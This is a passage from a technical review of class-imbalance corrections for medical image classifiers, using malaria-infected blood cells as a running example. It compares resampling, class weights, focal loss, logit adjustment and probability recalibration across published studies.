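The histograms can show that a network has memorized its infected cells, but not whether it did so because there were too few of them or because uninfected cells outnumbered them. Discarding uninfected cells changes only the ratio, so it addresses only the second cause. Many experiments change the number of rare examples and the ratio together, including the one by Buda and colleagues in which AUROC fell under imbalance.

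In theory, the two effects are easy to separate. The table below gives solutions to Lyu and colleagues' equations for 2,000 features and a true signal of 2.

| Infected training cells | Uninfected training cells | Infected cells missed | False alarm rate | Both errors without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 200 | 9,800 | 57% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 50 | 50 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
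| 50 | 2,450 | 97% | under 0.01% | 16% |

In this model, adding 9,600 uninfected cells to a balanced set of 400 raises the share of infected cells missed from 11% to 57%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the offset in the threshold. Once the developer removes the offset, the error is 8%, lower than with the balanced set, because the extra uninfected cells help the classifier find the direction that separates the two classes. Cutting the infected cells from 200 to 50 roughly doubles the error that remains without the offset, at either ratio. No choice of threshold can undo that, because having fewer infected cells makes the classifier worse at ranking infected cells above uninfected ones.

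Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring balance*, reached a compatible result by a different method, deriving exact formulas for linear classifiers in which the numbers of positive and negative examples are separate quantities. The AUROC hardly depended on the imbalance, while the balanced accuracy at the default threshold was best when the two classes were equal in size. They see the AUROC's stability as a weakness because it hides a real loss of sensitivity. The same stability makes the AUROC useful for telling ranking loss from threshold loss.

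Evidence from real networks is harder to interpret. In Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker's brain-tumor experiment, half of the training samples came from tumors regardless of the number of patients, so the class ratio of the training samples stayed the same.

| Patients in training | Sensitivity for tumor | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 84% |
| 19 | 56% | 83% |
| 38 | 60% | 86% |
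| 95 | 65% | 85% |

Raising the tumor share of the samples from 50% to 80% did not help. With 10 training patients, sensitivity fell from 41% to 36%. Balanced sampling had already removed the imbalance from training, but the network still missed most of the tumor tissue when trained on few tumors. For stroke lesions, sensitivity rose from 18% with 43 training patients to 50% with 145.

This is the best medical evidence here that scarcity does harm on its own, but it has two weaknesses. First, the number of healthy backgrounds fell along with the number of tumors, although the networks still labeled background almost perfectly. Second, all the sensitivities are for the default threshold. Since the tumor logits had moved toward the boundary, a lower threshold would probably have recovered some of the missed tissue, but with more false alarms.

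Fang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the number of rare images fixed and changing the ratio. Each rare class had five images from CIFAR-10 or six from FashionMNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing. Each common class had either the same number or a thousand times as many. Accuracy on new images of the rare classes was worse at 1,000 to 1, even though the networks had far more images to learn from overall. In some runs it was below 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

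Their follow-up shows how much of this loss was avoidable. On FashionMNIST at 1,000 to 1, one network recognized 20% of new images from the rare classes. When the researchers repeated the six training images of each rare class many times, it recognized 57%. Repetition adds no new information about rare classes, so scarcity cannot explain those 37 percentage points. In the least favorable case, however, repetition raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 8.1%. (The researchers chose the best number of repetitions on the test images, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be in practice.)

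This result does not contradict the theory. The networks often mistook rare classes for common ones, as expected if the boundary had moved toward the rare classes. Changing the threshold might have recovered part of the loss. The rest may come from minority collapse or from features that served mainly the common classes, neither of which occurs in a model with two classes and fixed features.

For a classifier that only separates infected from uninfected cells, the evidence on balance suggests that having few examples of the rare class limits what the model can learn, while a high imbalance ratio mostly hides what it has learned because the decision threshold is badly placed. With several rare classes, a high ratio can do more lasting damage. Both effects fade in larger datasets. Hong and Ling argue that, in their model, the effect of imbalance shrinks as the sample size grows.

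### A grid of learning curves

A developer can test this on the actual images by training the same network on several subsets. A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples, and here it needs two dimensions. In the running example, the grid could look like this, with the number of uninfected cells in each entry:

| Infected cells | Ratio 1 to 1 | Ratio 7 to 1 | Ratio 49 to 1 |
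|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 350 | 2,450 |
| 100 | 100 | 700 | 4,900 |
| 200 | 200 | 1,400 | 9,800 |

Each row varies the ratio at a fixed number of infected cells, and each column varies the number of infected cells at a fixed ratio. Every run should have the same validation set and the same number of training steps. An epoch on 100 cells has far fewer steps than one on 10,000, so with equal epochs the small sets would look worse for lack of training. Since 50 infected cells can be an easy or a difficult sample by chance, each entry needs several random draws. Each draw should select patients first and then cells, because cells from one patient tend to look alike.

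For every run, the developer records sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 and at a fixed, tolerable false alarm rate. If sensitivity falls along a row at the 0.5 threshold but not at the fixed false alarm rate, the ratio is causing only threshold loss. If it falls at both, the extra uninfected cells are harming the ranking, and changing the training may help. If sensitivity at the fixed false alarm rate rises along a row, the uninfected cells are useful and worth keeping.

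The developer can use the columns to decide whether to collect more infected cells. If sensitivity at the fixed false alarm rate is still rising between 100 and 200 infected cells, adding more, preferably from new patients, will probably raise it further. If sensitivity has leveled off below the requirement, more cells of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the developer should check the labels, the image resolution and the network.

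## Choosing a correction to the training

A developer who wants more sensitivity can retrain the network with a correction for class imbalance, or keep the network and lower its decision threshold. Lowering the threshold takes minutes, so retraining is worthwhile only if it raises sensitivity at the tolerable false alarm rate or reaches the same sensitivity in far fewer training steps. A rise in sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 is not enough to show either benefit.

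### Dropping healthy cells or repeating infected ones

Undersampling drops majority images until the classes are equal in size. In the running example, it keeps 200 of the 9,800 uninfected cells. Oversampling keeps every image and shows each infected cell 49 times per epoch. Many programs get nearly the same effect by filling half of each batch with infected cells drawn at random.

Both methods raise the training prevalence to 50%, so the log prior odds in the logit become 0 instead of −3.89. In the example with two bell curves, an ideal classifier trained this way makes the same calls at a threshold of 0.5 as the uncorrected one makes at 0.02. (Resampling also distorts the probabilities, which then have to be corrected before anyone relies on them.)

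Resampling can change the course of training. When half the cells in each batch are infected, the uninfected cells no longer dominate the early steps, and every step includes some cells with parasites.

Undersampling fails because it wastes data. The 9,600 discarded cells include examples of stain specks and odd shapes that the network must train on to distinguish them from parasites. A milder version draws a new set of 200 uninfected cells for each epoch, so the network eventually trains on most of the uninfected cells.

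Oversampling repeats the same 200 infected cells without adding new ones. After 30 epochs, the network has trained on each infected cell 1,470 times and each uninfected cell 30 times, which gives it many chances to memorize the infected cells.

### Class weights

Reweighting leaves the images alone and multiplies the loss of each class by a factor. The usual factor for class c, with N images in total, C classes and N_c images in the class, is

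w_c = N / (C · N_c)

For the running example, this gives a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 200) = 25 for each infected cell and 10,000 / (2 × 9,800) ≈ 0.51 for each uninfected one. Each class then has a total weight of 5,000.

In a group of cells that look alike, of which a share q is infected, the weighted loss is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = 49 · q / (1 − q)

The weights multiply the odds by 49, which adds 3.89 to the logit. An ideal classifier would still rank the cells in the same order, so the weights would only have the same effect as lowering the threshold. As with resampling, any further benefit must come from how a real network trains.

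### Same average, different noise

Weights and resampling give the same average gradient, but not the same scatter around it. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020), the variance follows from a simple model in which all images of a class have the same gradient. Write g₊ for the gradient of an infected cell's loss and g₋ for that of an uninfected cell. If training draws one image per step and gives each class half the influence, the average squared length of the step's gradient is

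with balanced sampling: 0.5 ‖g₊‖² + 0.5 ‖g₋‖²

with class weights: 12.5 ‖g₊‖² + 0.26 ‖g₋‖²

The 12.5 is 25² × 0.02, because an infected cell is drawn only 2% of the time but then has a weight of 25. Subtracting the squared average gradient, which is the same for both methods, leaves the variance. If the two classes' gradients are equally long and cancel on average, the weighted version has about 13 times the variance. A developer would then need weighted batches of about 408 cells to match the noise level of balanced batches of 32.

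An and colleagues also worked out how noise limits the learning rate. Their example has one parameter and two valleys in the loss, one for each class. With almost equal target shares and a sampling ratio of 49 to 1, their condition implies that training can settle in the minority class's valley only if the learning rate is at most 0.08 with weighting, or 2 with resampling. In a simulation with a 9-to-1 ratio, the weighted run started near the better valley but jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while the resampled run stayed near the better one.

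The practical advice from this example also applies to a network with millions of weights, although such a network is very different. If the loss on infected cells fluctuates widely under class weights, the developer should try a lower learning rate, larger batches or balanced sampling before giving up on rebalancing.

One compromise is to compute the weights within each batch. In a batch of 32 with one infected cell, that cell gets a weight of 16 instead of 25. If there are two, each gets 8. Batches without infected cells still update the network from uninfected cells alone.

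### Why weights can wear off

Class weights can lose their effect once a network classifies all its training images correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. Networks with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks with the same class weights but different random starting points (78%).

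A small calculation shows why. Suppose the nearest infected and uninfected training cells lie a distance of 1 apart, with the boundary somewhere between them, and the logit rises by k per unit of distance. For cells well on the correct side, the loss is close to e^(−|z|), so training settles where

25 · e^(−k·d₊) = 0.51 · e^(−k·d₋)

Here d₊ and d₋ are the distances from the boundary to the nearest infected and uninfected cell. Taking logarithms gives d₊ − d₋ = 3.89 / k. At k = 10, 0.69 of the gap is on the infected side of the boundary, which gives new infected cells more room. But once the network separates the classes, it can always lower the loss further by increasing k. At k = 100, the infected side has only 0.52 of the gap, so the weights barely shift the boundary.

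This matches the theory for linear classifiers, in which long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the training images lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted. In that theory, repeating images doesn't move the boundary either, so oversampling has the same weakness. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained the fading that Byrd and Lipton had observed.

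Three details matter for medical classifiers.

- The fading is slow. A language model that people normally fine-tune for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. If training stops early, the weights still have an effect.
- Weight decay preserved some of the effect because it keeps the logits from growing without limit. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.
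- When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class and used weights to make up for it, the networks still assigned more test images to the larger class.

The last result is the most worrying for a blood-smear classifier that has memorized its 200 infected cells. A developer who raises the weight from 25 to 50 at that point may see no change because the weight no longer controls the boundary, but the imbalance may still be doing harm.

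### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed a loss for programs that check about 100,000 places in a photograph for objects and find nearly all of them empty. If p_t is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the focal loss is

−(1 − p_t)^γ · ln p_t

With γ = 0, the focal loss is the same as the cross-entropy loss. Lin, Goyal and colleagues got the best results with γ = 2, which reduces the loss for an image with p_t = 0.9 to a hundredth of its cross-entropy value. If the model gives an uninfected cell a 0.02 probability of infection, the loss falls to 1/2,500 of that value, while an infected cell given the same probability keeps 96% of its loss.

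Focal loss is meant for training in which many easy negatives dominate the loss. It does little to shift the decision threshold, because it treats the two classes alike. If 2% of a group of similar cells are infected, the focal loss is lowest when the classifier predicts a probability of about 0.19, which is higher than 0.02 but still far below 0.5. A group that is half infected still gets 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.5 an ideal classifier trained with focal loss would make the same calls as one trained with cross-entropy. Developers often add class weights to the focal loss, and those weights do shift the threshold.

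Results on medical images fit this account. *DAL* compared losses on seven types of skin lesion and found that focal loss raised sensitivity for the rarest type from 39% to 44%, while batch-wise class weights raised it to 67%. Focal loss can also make a small dataset harder to learn from, because a mislabeled cell is always a "hard" example and keeps its full loss.

The same 2017 paper also describes a simpler method. Before training, the researchers set the network's output constant so that every location started with a low probability of containing an object, such as 0.01. This made training more stable with either loss. For the running example, the starting constant would be −3.89. The network then doesn't have to spend its first steps learning the class frequencies.

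### Adjusted logits and wider margins

Class weights multiply the loss from outside. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, put the class frequencies inside the logarithm instead. During training, the program adds the log prior odds to the network's own score z and computes the cross-entropy loss from the sum. With a ratio of 49 to 1 this gives

loss of an infected cell = ln(1 + 49 e^(−z))

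loss of an uninfected cell = ln(1 + e^z / 49)

After training, the developer uses z without the added constant. During training, an infected cell at z = 0 has a loss of 3.91, and the loss falls below 0.69 only when z is above 3.89. The network therefore has to learn to give infected cells a z well above the boundary.

For several classes, with π_j the share of class j in training and τ a strength that is usually 1, the loss of an image of class y is

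ln[1 + Σ (π_j / π_y)^τ · e^(z_j − z_y)]

where the sum runs over the other classes. The demand depends on both classes in each pair. With the BBBC041 training counts, a gametocyte's score has a handicap of 6.3 against uninfected cells but only 0.2 against schizonts, which are almost as rare. A single class weight can't make that distinction.

A developer can also train normally and subtract the logarithm of each class share afterward. According to Menon and colleagues, adjusting during or after training gives the same classifier for simple models with a single best solution, but a neural network may reach a different solution if the adjustment is made during training. The adjustment during training can also lose its effect. For large z, ln(1 + 49e^(−z)) is almost exactly 49e^(−z), so the adjustment acts like a class weight when the network's logits are very large. Like a new threshold, it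 can't make new infected cells resemble the 200 in the training set.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, started from that scarcity. Their bound on the error of a class with n training images and a margin γ is proportional to 1 / (γ√n). Moving the boundary widens one class's margin at the expense of the other's, and the sum of the two bounds is lowest when each margin is proportional to

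1 / n^(1/4)

Their loss, LDAM, subtracts such a margin from the score of the correct class during training. It also scales the features and the output vectors to a length of 1, which stops the network from making the margin negligible by inflating its scores.

With 49 uninfected cells for each infected one, the infected class gets a margin 2.6 times as wide as the uninfected class's, which is a mild correction. In the linear example with nine uninfected cells per infected one, a ratio of 9 removed the offset of −0.8. The fourth-root rule gives a ratio of 1.7 and leaves an offset of −0.53. Menon and colleagues object that LDAM wouldn't reach the lowest average error across classes even with unlimited data.

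Cao and colleagues also found that, before the learning rate was lowered, networks trained with class weights or resampling had learned worse features than networks trained normally. They therefore recommend training normally first, then with class weights and a smaller learning rate. In the experiments of Francazi and colleagues, however, using balanced batches from the start worked much better than using ordinary ones. The two groups used different data and measures, so a developer has reason to try both schedules.

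Combining corrections is risky. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a test on 100 classes of everyday photographs, where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest.

| Correction | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 64.3% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

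Together, the two methods corrected for the same imbalance twice. In the two-curve example, a double correction would put the boundary at s = −0.95, where the classifier finds nearly every infected cell but also flags about 8,100 of the 9,800 uninfected ones. Buda and colleagues, however, got good accuracy from oversampling followed by division by the original class shares, probably because oversampling had removed only part of the bias in their networks. No formula gives the remaining bias, so the developer has to set the final threshold using validation data.

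### Synthetic minority images

SMOTE, the oldest widely used method for making synthetic examples, picks a minority example x, finds a similar one x′ and creates a new one between them:

x_new = x + λ (x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Blending examples this way can work for a table of blood pressures and ages. Blending the pixels of two blood cells produces an overlay with two faint parasites. Scholz, Erdur and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance-aware loss functions improve medical image classification*, note that such blends of images rarely look sensible. Chen and colleagues left SMOTE out of their image experiments for a similar reason. When they tested it on hospital records, it lowered the F1 score of all four models.

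Generative networks can make more realistic images, but they take a lot of computing and effort, and Scholz and colleagues point out that realistic images of a rare class are difficult to produce. A generator trained on 200 infected cells has only the parasites in those cells to learn from. It may show them with new stains or in new positions, which could help, but it has no information about forms missing from those 200 cells.

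Synthetic images can also make test results unreliable. *Improving Diagnostic Performance on Small and Imbalanced Datasets* (Hlali, Ben Yakhlef and El Hazzat, 2025) combined retinal scans of the same disease in groups of three. It made 1,540 composites for each of the seven classes, which is the number of different trios that the rarest disease's 22 scans can form. A network trained on these composites reached 99.6% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation.

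But the study split the composites into folds instead of splitting the original scans first. Each scan of the rarest disease appears in 210 trios, so nearly every scan in a validation fold was probably in the training folds too. A clinic would also have to know that three scans show the same disease before it could combine them. The 99.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well the network would recognize the disease in a new patient. Developers should make synthetic images, like rotated copies, only after the split and only from the training patients' images.

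### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained network has already learned filters for edges, textures and shapes from many other images. The developer replaces its last layer and trains the network on blood cells, either freezing the older layers or adjusting them slightly (fine-tuning). This targets scarcity more directly than the other changes to training, because the network then has much less to learn from the 200 infected cells.

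The networks in *DAL* started from weights learned on ImageNet. Only the new layers were trained for the first five of 30 epochs, and the whole network was trained after that. Caution about training the whole network makes sense when a class is rare, since adjusting millions of weights lets the network memorize the few examples of that class. The subtitle of *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* is "Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts". Byrd and Lipton's results imply that short fine-tuning has another advantage, because it ends before the class weights lose their effect.

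A newer or larger pretrained model isn't automatically better. On bone X-rays, Chen and colleagues compared DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, with DINOv2, a newer vision transformer. Without any correction, DenseNet had an AUROC of 0.866 and DINOv2 had 0.859. A network pretrained on everyday photographs may lack filters for the features that matter under a microscope, and pretraining can't make up for parasite stages missing from the training images. A developer can measure the benefit of pretraining by repeating the grid of learning curves with a pretrained network and comparing the rows with 50 infected cells, where pretraining should help most.

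### An early large comparison

The best-known case for oversampling comes from a 2018 study by Buda and colleagues, who made some classes rare in three balanced datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. They trained 22,500 networks on the digits alone, with one to nine rare classes and class ratios of up to 5,000 to 1. Every network started from random weights, and the test sets had equal numbers from each class. The main measure was the AUROC averaged over classes, so a badly placed threshold could not affect the comparison.

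In tests on digits and small photographs, oversampling performed best in almost every setting and never did much worse than no correction. Undersampling was often worse than no correction. Oversampling worked best when it removed the imbalance completely, and it did not widen the gap between training and test accuracy. The methods ranked differently on ImageNet.

| Rare classes (of 1,000) | Ratio | No correction | Oversampling | Undersampling |
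|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 to 1 | 99.41 | 99.35 | 96.85 |
| 800 | 50 to 1 | 96.31 | 95.06 | 94.98 |
| 900 | 100 to 1 (average of three runs) | 90.42 | 88.31 | 85.39 |

The researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance. In the last row, though, all three uncorrected runs did better than all three oversampled ones.

They also tested whether the damage came from the class ratio or just from having fewer images. Oversampling improved the AUROC without adding any new images, so the shortage of images can't have been the whole cause. But the AUROC was still lower than with the full dataset, so balancing the classes didn't undo all the harm. In another comparison, with the total number of images held equal, performance dropped more when half of the classes were at the minimum size than when class sizes fell gradually.

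The first of these arguments is the strongest, but all networks for a dataset had the same number of training steps, so oversampling may only have helped them learn the rare classes sooner. The last comparison is weaker because the number of images in the rare classes changed along with the ratio. For CIFAR-10, the researchers kept the best of eight runs by its score on the test set, which inflates all the results and favors methods whose results vary a lot.

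Buda and colleagues' experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They show that rebalancing can improve ranking when a network is trained from scratch, though not on every dataset.

### Bone X-rays with tuned thresholds

A fairer test for a medical classifier compares all methods, including no correction, each at its own best threshold. Chen and colleagues did this in May 2026 in the bone X-ray experiment mentioned earlier. They removed abnormal images from a public dataset, MURA, leaving 19,741 normal and 3,948 abnormal images for training, a ratio of 5 to 1. For each method they chose the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data, and they repeated every experiment five times. One method, direct F1 optimization, trains the network on a smooth version of the F1 score that uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. The figures for DenseNet-169 are means with the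 spread between runs.

| Correction | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 93.3% | 0.750 ± 0.010 | 0.866 ± 0.003 |
| Oversampling | 66.1% | 91.7% | 0.755 ± 0.014 | 0.861 ± 0.002 |
| Class weights | 63.3% | 93.0% | 0.741 ± 0.014 | 0.862 ± 0.007 |
| Direct F1 optimization | 61.6% | 94.3% | 0.734 ± 0.017 | 0.861 ± 0.003 |
| Undersampling | 61.9% | 91.4% | 0.723 ± 0.009 | 0.847 ± 0.017 |

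Oversampling raised F1 by 0.005, well within the spread between runs. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points and specificity fell by 1.6 points, as would happen with a slightly lower threshold. AUROC fell slightly. Undersampling was worse on every measure, as expected after discarding four fifths of the normal images.

With DINOv2, direct F1 optimization gave the best F1 (0.733, against 0.725 without correction) but lowered the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.825. The method improved one operating point but made the ranking worse elsewhere, so it would be a poor choice for a clinic with a different tolerance for false alarms.

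The image results of Chen and colleagues don't support their conclusion that oversampling and class weights are the most consistently useful corrections for powerful models. The clearest gain was on text, where oversampling raised the F1 score of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 0.743 to 0.780 in a search for sentences about drug side effects.

There is also a problem with the published numbers. The stated test set has 333 abnormal images and 1,667 normal ones, a prevalence of 17%. But the uncorrected DenseNet's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value (89.8%) fit together only if about 48% of the test images were abnormal:

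π / (1 − π) = (0.898 / 0.102) × (0.067 / 0.644) = 0.92, so π = 0.48

The accuracy of 79.5% implies the same share. At a prevalence of 17%, the positive predictive value would be 66% and the F1 score 0.65. Perhaps the test set still included the abnormal images that the researchers had meant to remove. Prevalence doesn't affect the AUROC, so the comparison of ranking is still valid. The F1 scores are a less reliable guide to performance at a class ratio of 5 to 1.

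The experiment had a mild imbalance and nearly 4,000 abnormal training images. It is good evidence that rebalancing adds nothing in that situation once the threshold is right, but it doesn't show what would happen with 200 infected cells at an imbalance of 49 to 1, where early training is much more lopsided.

### Specialized losses

Most papers that propose a new loss for imbalanced medical images report larger gains, usually without tuning the baseline's threshold. Scholz and colleagues classified brain tumors from the MRI scans of 1,174 patients, about 80% of whom had the most common type. Balanced accuracy was 55% with cross-entropy, 59% with class weights and 61% with oversampling. Adding a smooth F1 loss to oversampling raised it to 62%, a difference within the spread between runs. When they used the F1 loss alone on photographs of the eye, the network identified no cases of early glaucoma.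 They describe no threshold tuning in the main text, so the six-point gain from oversampling may come mostly from shifting the decision boundary.

Hybrid losses also show no clear advantage over simple ones. Sadi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2022) added focal loss and LDAM together in *LMFLOSS* and reported gains on four medical datasets. On eye photographs, however, a weighted cross-entropy loss was slightly better than the hybrid with two of the three networks they tried.

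The angular loss in *DAL*, from November 2026, is one of the newest of these methods. It scores a class by the angle θ between the image's features and the class's output vector, and during training it adds a margin m to the angle of the correct class:

score of the correct class = s · cos(θ + m)

score of any other class = s · cos θ

The scale s is 4 for a dataset with seven types of skin lesion. The margin ranges from 0 for the most common class in a batch to 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, for the rarest, so images of rare classes have to lie closer to their own output vector. Class weights computed for each batch multiply the loss. The table gives the sensitivity for some of the classes, averaged over five runs.

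| Class | Share of images | Cross-entropy | Batch weights | Angular loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: dermatofibroma | 1.1% | 38.7% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Skin: melanoma | 11.1% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 69.1% |
| Skin: ordinary moles | 66.9% | 91.1% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| Retina: severe diabetic disease | 5.3% | 14.9% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| Retina: no disease | 49.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Digestive tract: rarest classes | – | 0% | 4.4% | 9.5% |

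The gains for rare classes are large, and so are some of the losses for common ones. On the skin images, sensitivity rose by 42 percentage points for dermatofibroma, a harmless nodule, and fell by 13 for ordinary moles. Subtracting the log of each class's share from the cross-entropy baseline's scores would also raise sensitivity for rare classes and lower it for common ones. The comparison doesn't include this adjustment or describe any threshold tuning for the baseline, so we don't know how much the ranking improved, if at all.

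In an experiment that removed parts of the method, batch weights alone gave a balanced accuracy of 67.9% on the skin images. Switching to angular scores with a scale of 4 and no margin raised it to 72.4%, and the adaptive margin added only 1.1 points. The small scale keeps the logits between −4 and 4, which may stop the class weights from losing their effect during training. Without class weights, the angular scores made performance on the rare classes worse.

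A malaria developer can't copy the method directly for a two-class classifier, because it sets the scale in proportion to ln(C − 1), where C is the number of classes, and this is 0 when C is 2. The method could be worth trying for a classifier of parasite stages, which has more classes, alongside an uncorrected network and a tuned threshold for comparison.

### Which correction to try first

Rebalancing improved ranking for digits and small photographs but not for ImageNet or bone X-rays, so the evidence for images is mixed. The developer should change one thing at a time, repeat each run with several random starting points, and compare sensitivity at the tolerable false alarm rate on the same validation patients. If a correction's gain is smaller than the spread between runs, the simpler network is the better choice.

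| What the measurements show | Diagnosed cause | First correction to try |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity is too low at 0.5 but sufficient at the tolerable false alarm rate | Decision threshold | Move the threshold and keep the network |
| Sensitivity on infected training cells is low and still rising | Unfinished training | Train longer, starting the output constant at the log prior odds; then try balanced batches |
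| The loss on infected cells jumps about under class weights | Noisy gradients | Replace the weights with balanced batches, or lower the learning rate |
| Infected training cells score far higher than new ones from the same patients | Too few examples | Collect more infected cells; meanwhile, fine-tune a pretrained network lightly |
| Scores drop only for cells from new patients | Too few patients or stains | Add slides from more patients and clinics |
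| At a fixed number of infected cells, adding uninfected ones lowers sensitivity at the tolerable false alarm rate | Imbalance ratio harms the ranking | Balanced batches, keeping all the uninfected cells |
| The network confuses two rare stages even in its training set | Minority collapse | Oversample the rare stages, then try logit adjustment instead |

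## Correcting the probabilities and setting the threshold

Balanced batches and class weights raise a network's probabilities along with its sensitivity. With either method, the probabilities suit a population in which half of the cells are infected, but only 2% are infected in the running example. A developer who wants only a list of suspicious cells can read a threshold off the ROC curve without correcting the probabilities. Anyone who shows the probabilities to a clinician, combines them across cells or weighs them against the harm from errors has to correct them first.

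### How balanced training inflates risk

Full balancing adds 3.89, the logarithm of the original imbalance ratio, to every logit, which multiplies the predicted odds by 49. If 2% of a group of similar cells are infected, their odds rise from 1 to 49 to 1 to 1, and the network assigns each cell a probability of 50% instead of 2%.

| True share of infected cells | Probability after balanced training |
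|---|---|
| 0.25% | 11% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% |

Dividing the odds by the imbalance ratio r undoes the shift:

corrected p = p / [p + r (1 − p)]

With r = 49, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.02 and 0.9 becomes 0.16. If the developer reduced the class ratio without fully balancing the classes, for example from 49 to 7, r is 49 / 7 = 7. For class weights, r is the weight of an infected cell divided by that of an uninfected one, which is again 49 in the running example. After logit adjustment during training, the developer gets the natural probabilities by leaving the added constant in the logit.

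The correction subtracts the same number, ln r, from every logit, so the ROC curve stays the same. It assumes that balancing added exactly ln r to every logit, as theory predicts.

### Ovarian tumors

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the effect using the records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumor in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumors were malignant. The researchers used logistic regression to predict malignancy from the woman's age, the tumor's largest diameter and the number of small growths on it. They trained the model on the original data and on three balanced versions, made by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE.

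Without correction, standard logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96% at a threshold of 0.5. Balancing the data raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and lowered specificity to between 74% and 78%. Moving the original model's threshold to 0.192 instead, the share of malignant tumors in the training set, gave results in the same ranges. The average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method, so balancing had no advantage over moving the threshold.

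The probabilities got much worse, as the calibration intercept shows. This is the number a that fits best in

true logit = a + predicted logit

on the test patients. It is 0 if the predictions are right on average and negative if they are too high. The original model had an intercept of 0.06, and the models trained on balanced data had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50. The training set had 518 malignant tumors and 2,177 benign ones, so the formula predicts ln(518 / 2,177) = −1.44, in the middle of that range.

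An error of this size changes treatment. Suppose a hospital refers women to a specialist surgeon when their risk is above 30%. With the balanced model, a predicted 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, so the hospital would refer many women whose true risk is below its threshold. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the effect on such decisions using net benefit, which credits each true positive and subtracts each false positive with a weight set by the threshold. For thresholds of 30% or higher, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, which is worse than referring nobody.

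In their simulations of rarer events, the median intercept after balancing was −2.1 or lower when 10% of patients had the event, and −4.5 or lower when 1% did. The formula gives −2.20 and −4.60. Refitting only the intercept on the original, imbalanced data brought nearly all the medians back to within 0.07 of zero. After SMOTE, and to a lesser extent after plain oversampling, the probabilities were also too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low, and refitting the intercept did not fix this. The calibration slope, which is the best multiplier b for the predicted logit, measures this problem. A value below 1 means that the logits are too spread out.

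### Ten clinical datasets

The ovarian example used logistic regression, a simple model, with three predictors. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with about 606,000 patients, using boosted trees (many small decision trees added together), random forests, a neural network and other models. Balancing lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and made the probabilities less accurate. The table compares some of the paper's calibration intercepts with the formula.

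| Task and model | Positive cases | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Survival of sepsis, boosted trees | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
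| Death in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

After undersampling, the formula is close in every row. For sepsis, the sign is reversed because the positive class is survival, the common outcome. After oversampling, the formula is close in four rows but badly wrong in the last, where subtracting 3.03 from every logit would turn an overestimate into a large underestimate.

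Memorization may explain the exception. The sepsis model used only age, sex and the number of earlier episodes, so it could not tell individual patients apart. The intensive-care model used vital signs, laboratory values and treatments. A flexible model with that much detail can give high probabilities to the few patients whose records it was trained on many times, while barely changing the probabilities for new patients. Andersen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

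Some of the study's numbers are hard to accept. In a dataset on heart deaths among people with prediabetes, the uncorrected logistic regression has an intercept of −3.30, as if someone had already balanced its training data. Undersampling did raise the AUROC of one model, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements, from 0.88 to 0.91.

Researchers seldom check calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, found no calibration measure in any of 71 empirical studies. It also describes 2025 simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage from balancing.

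### After synthetic oversampling

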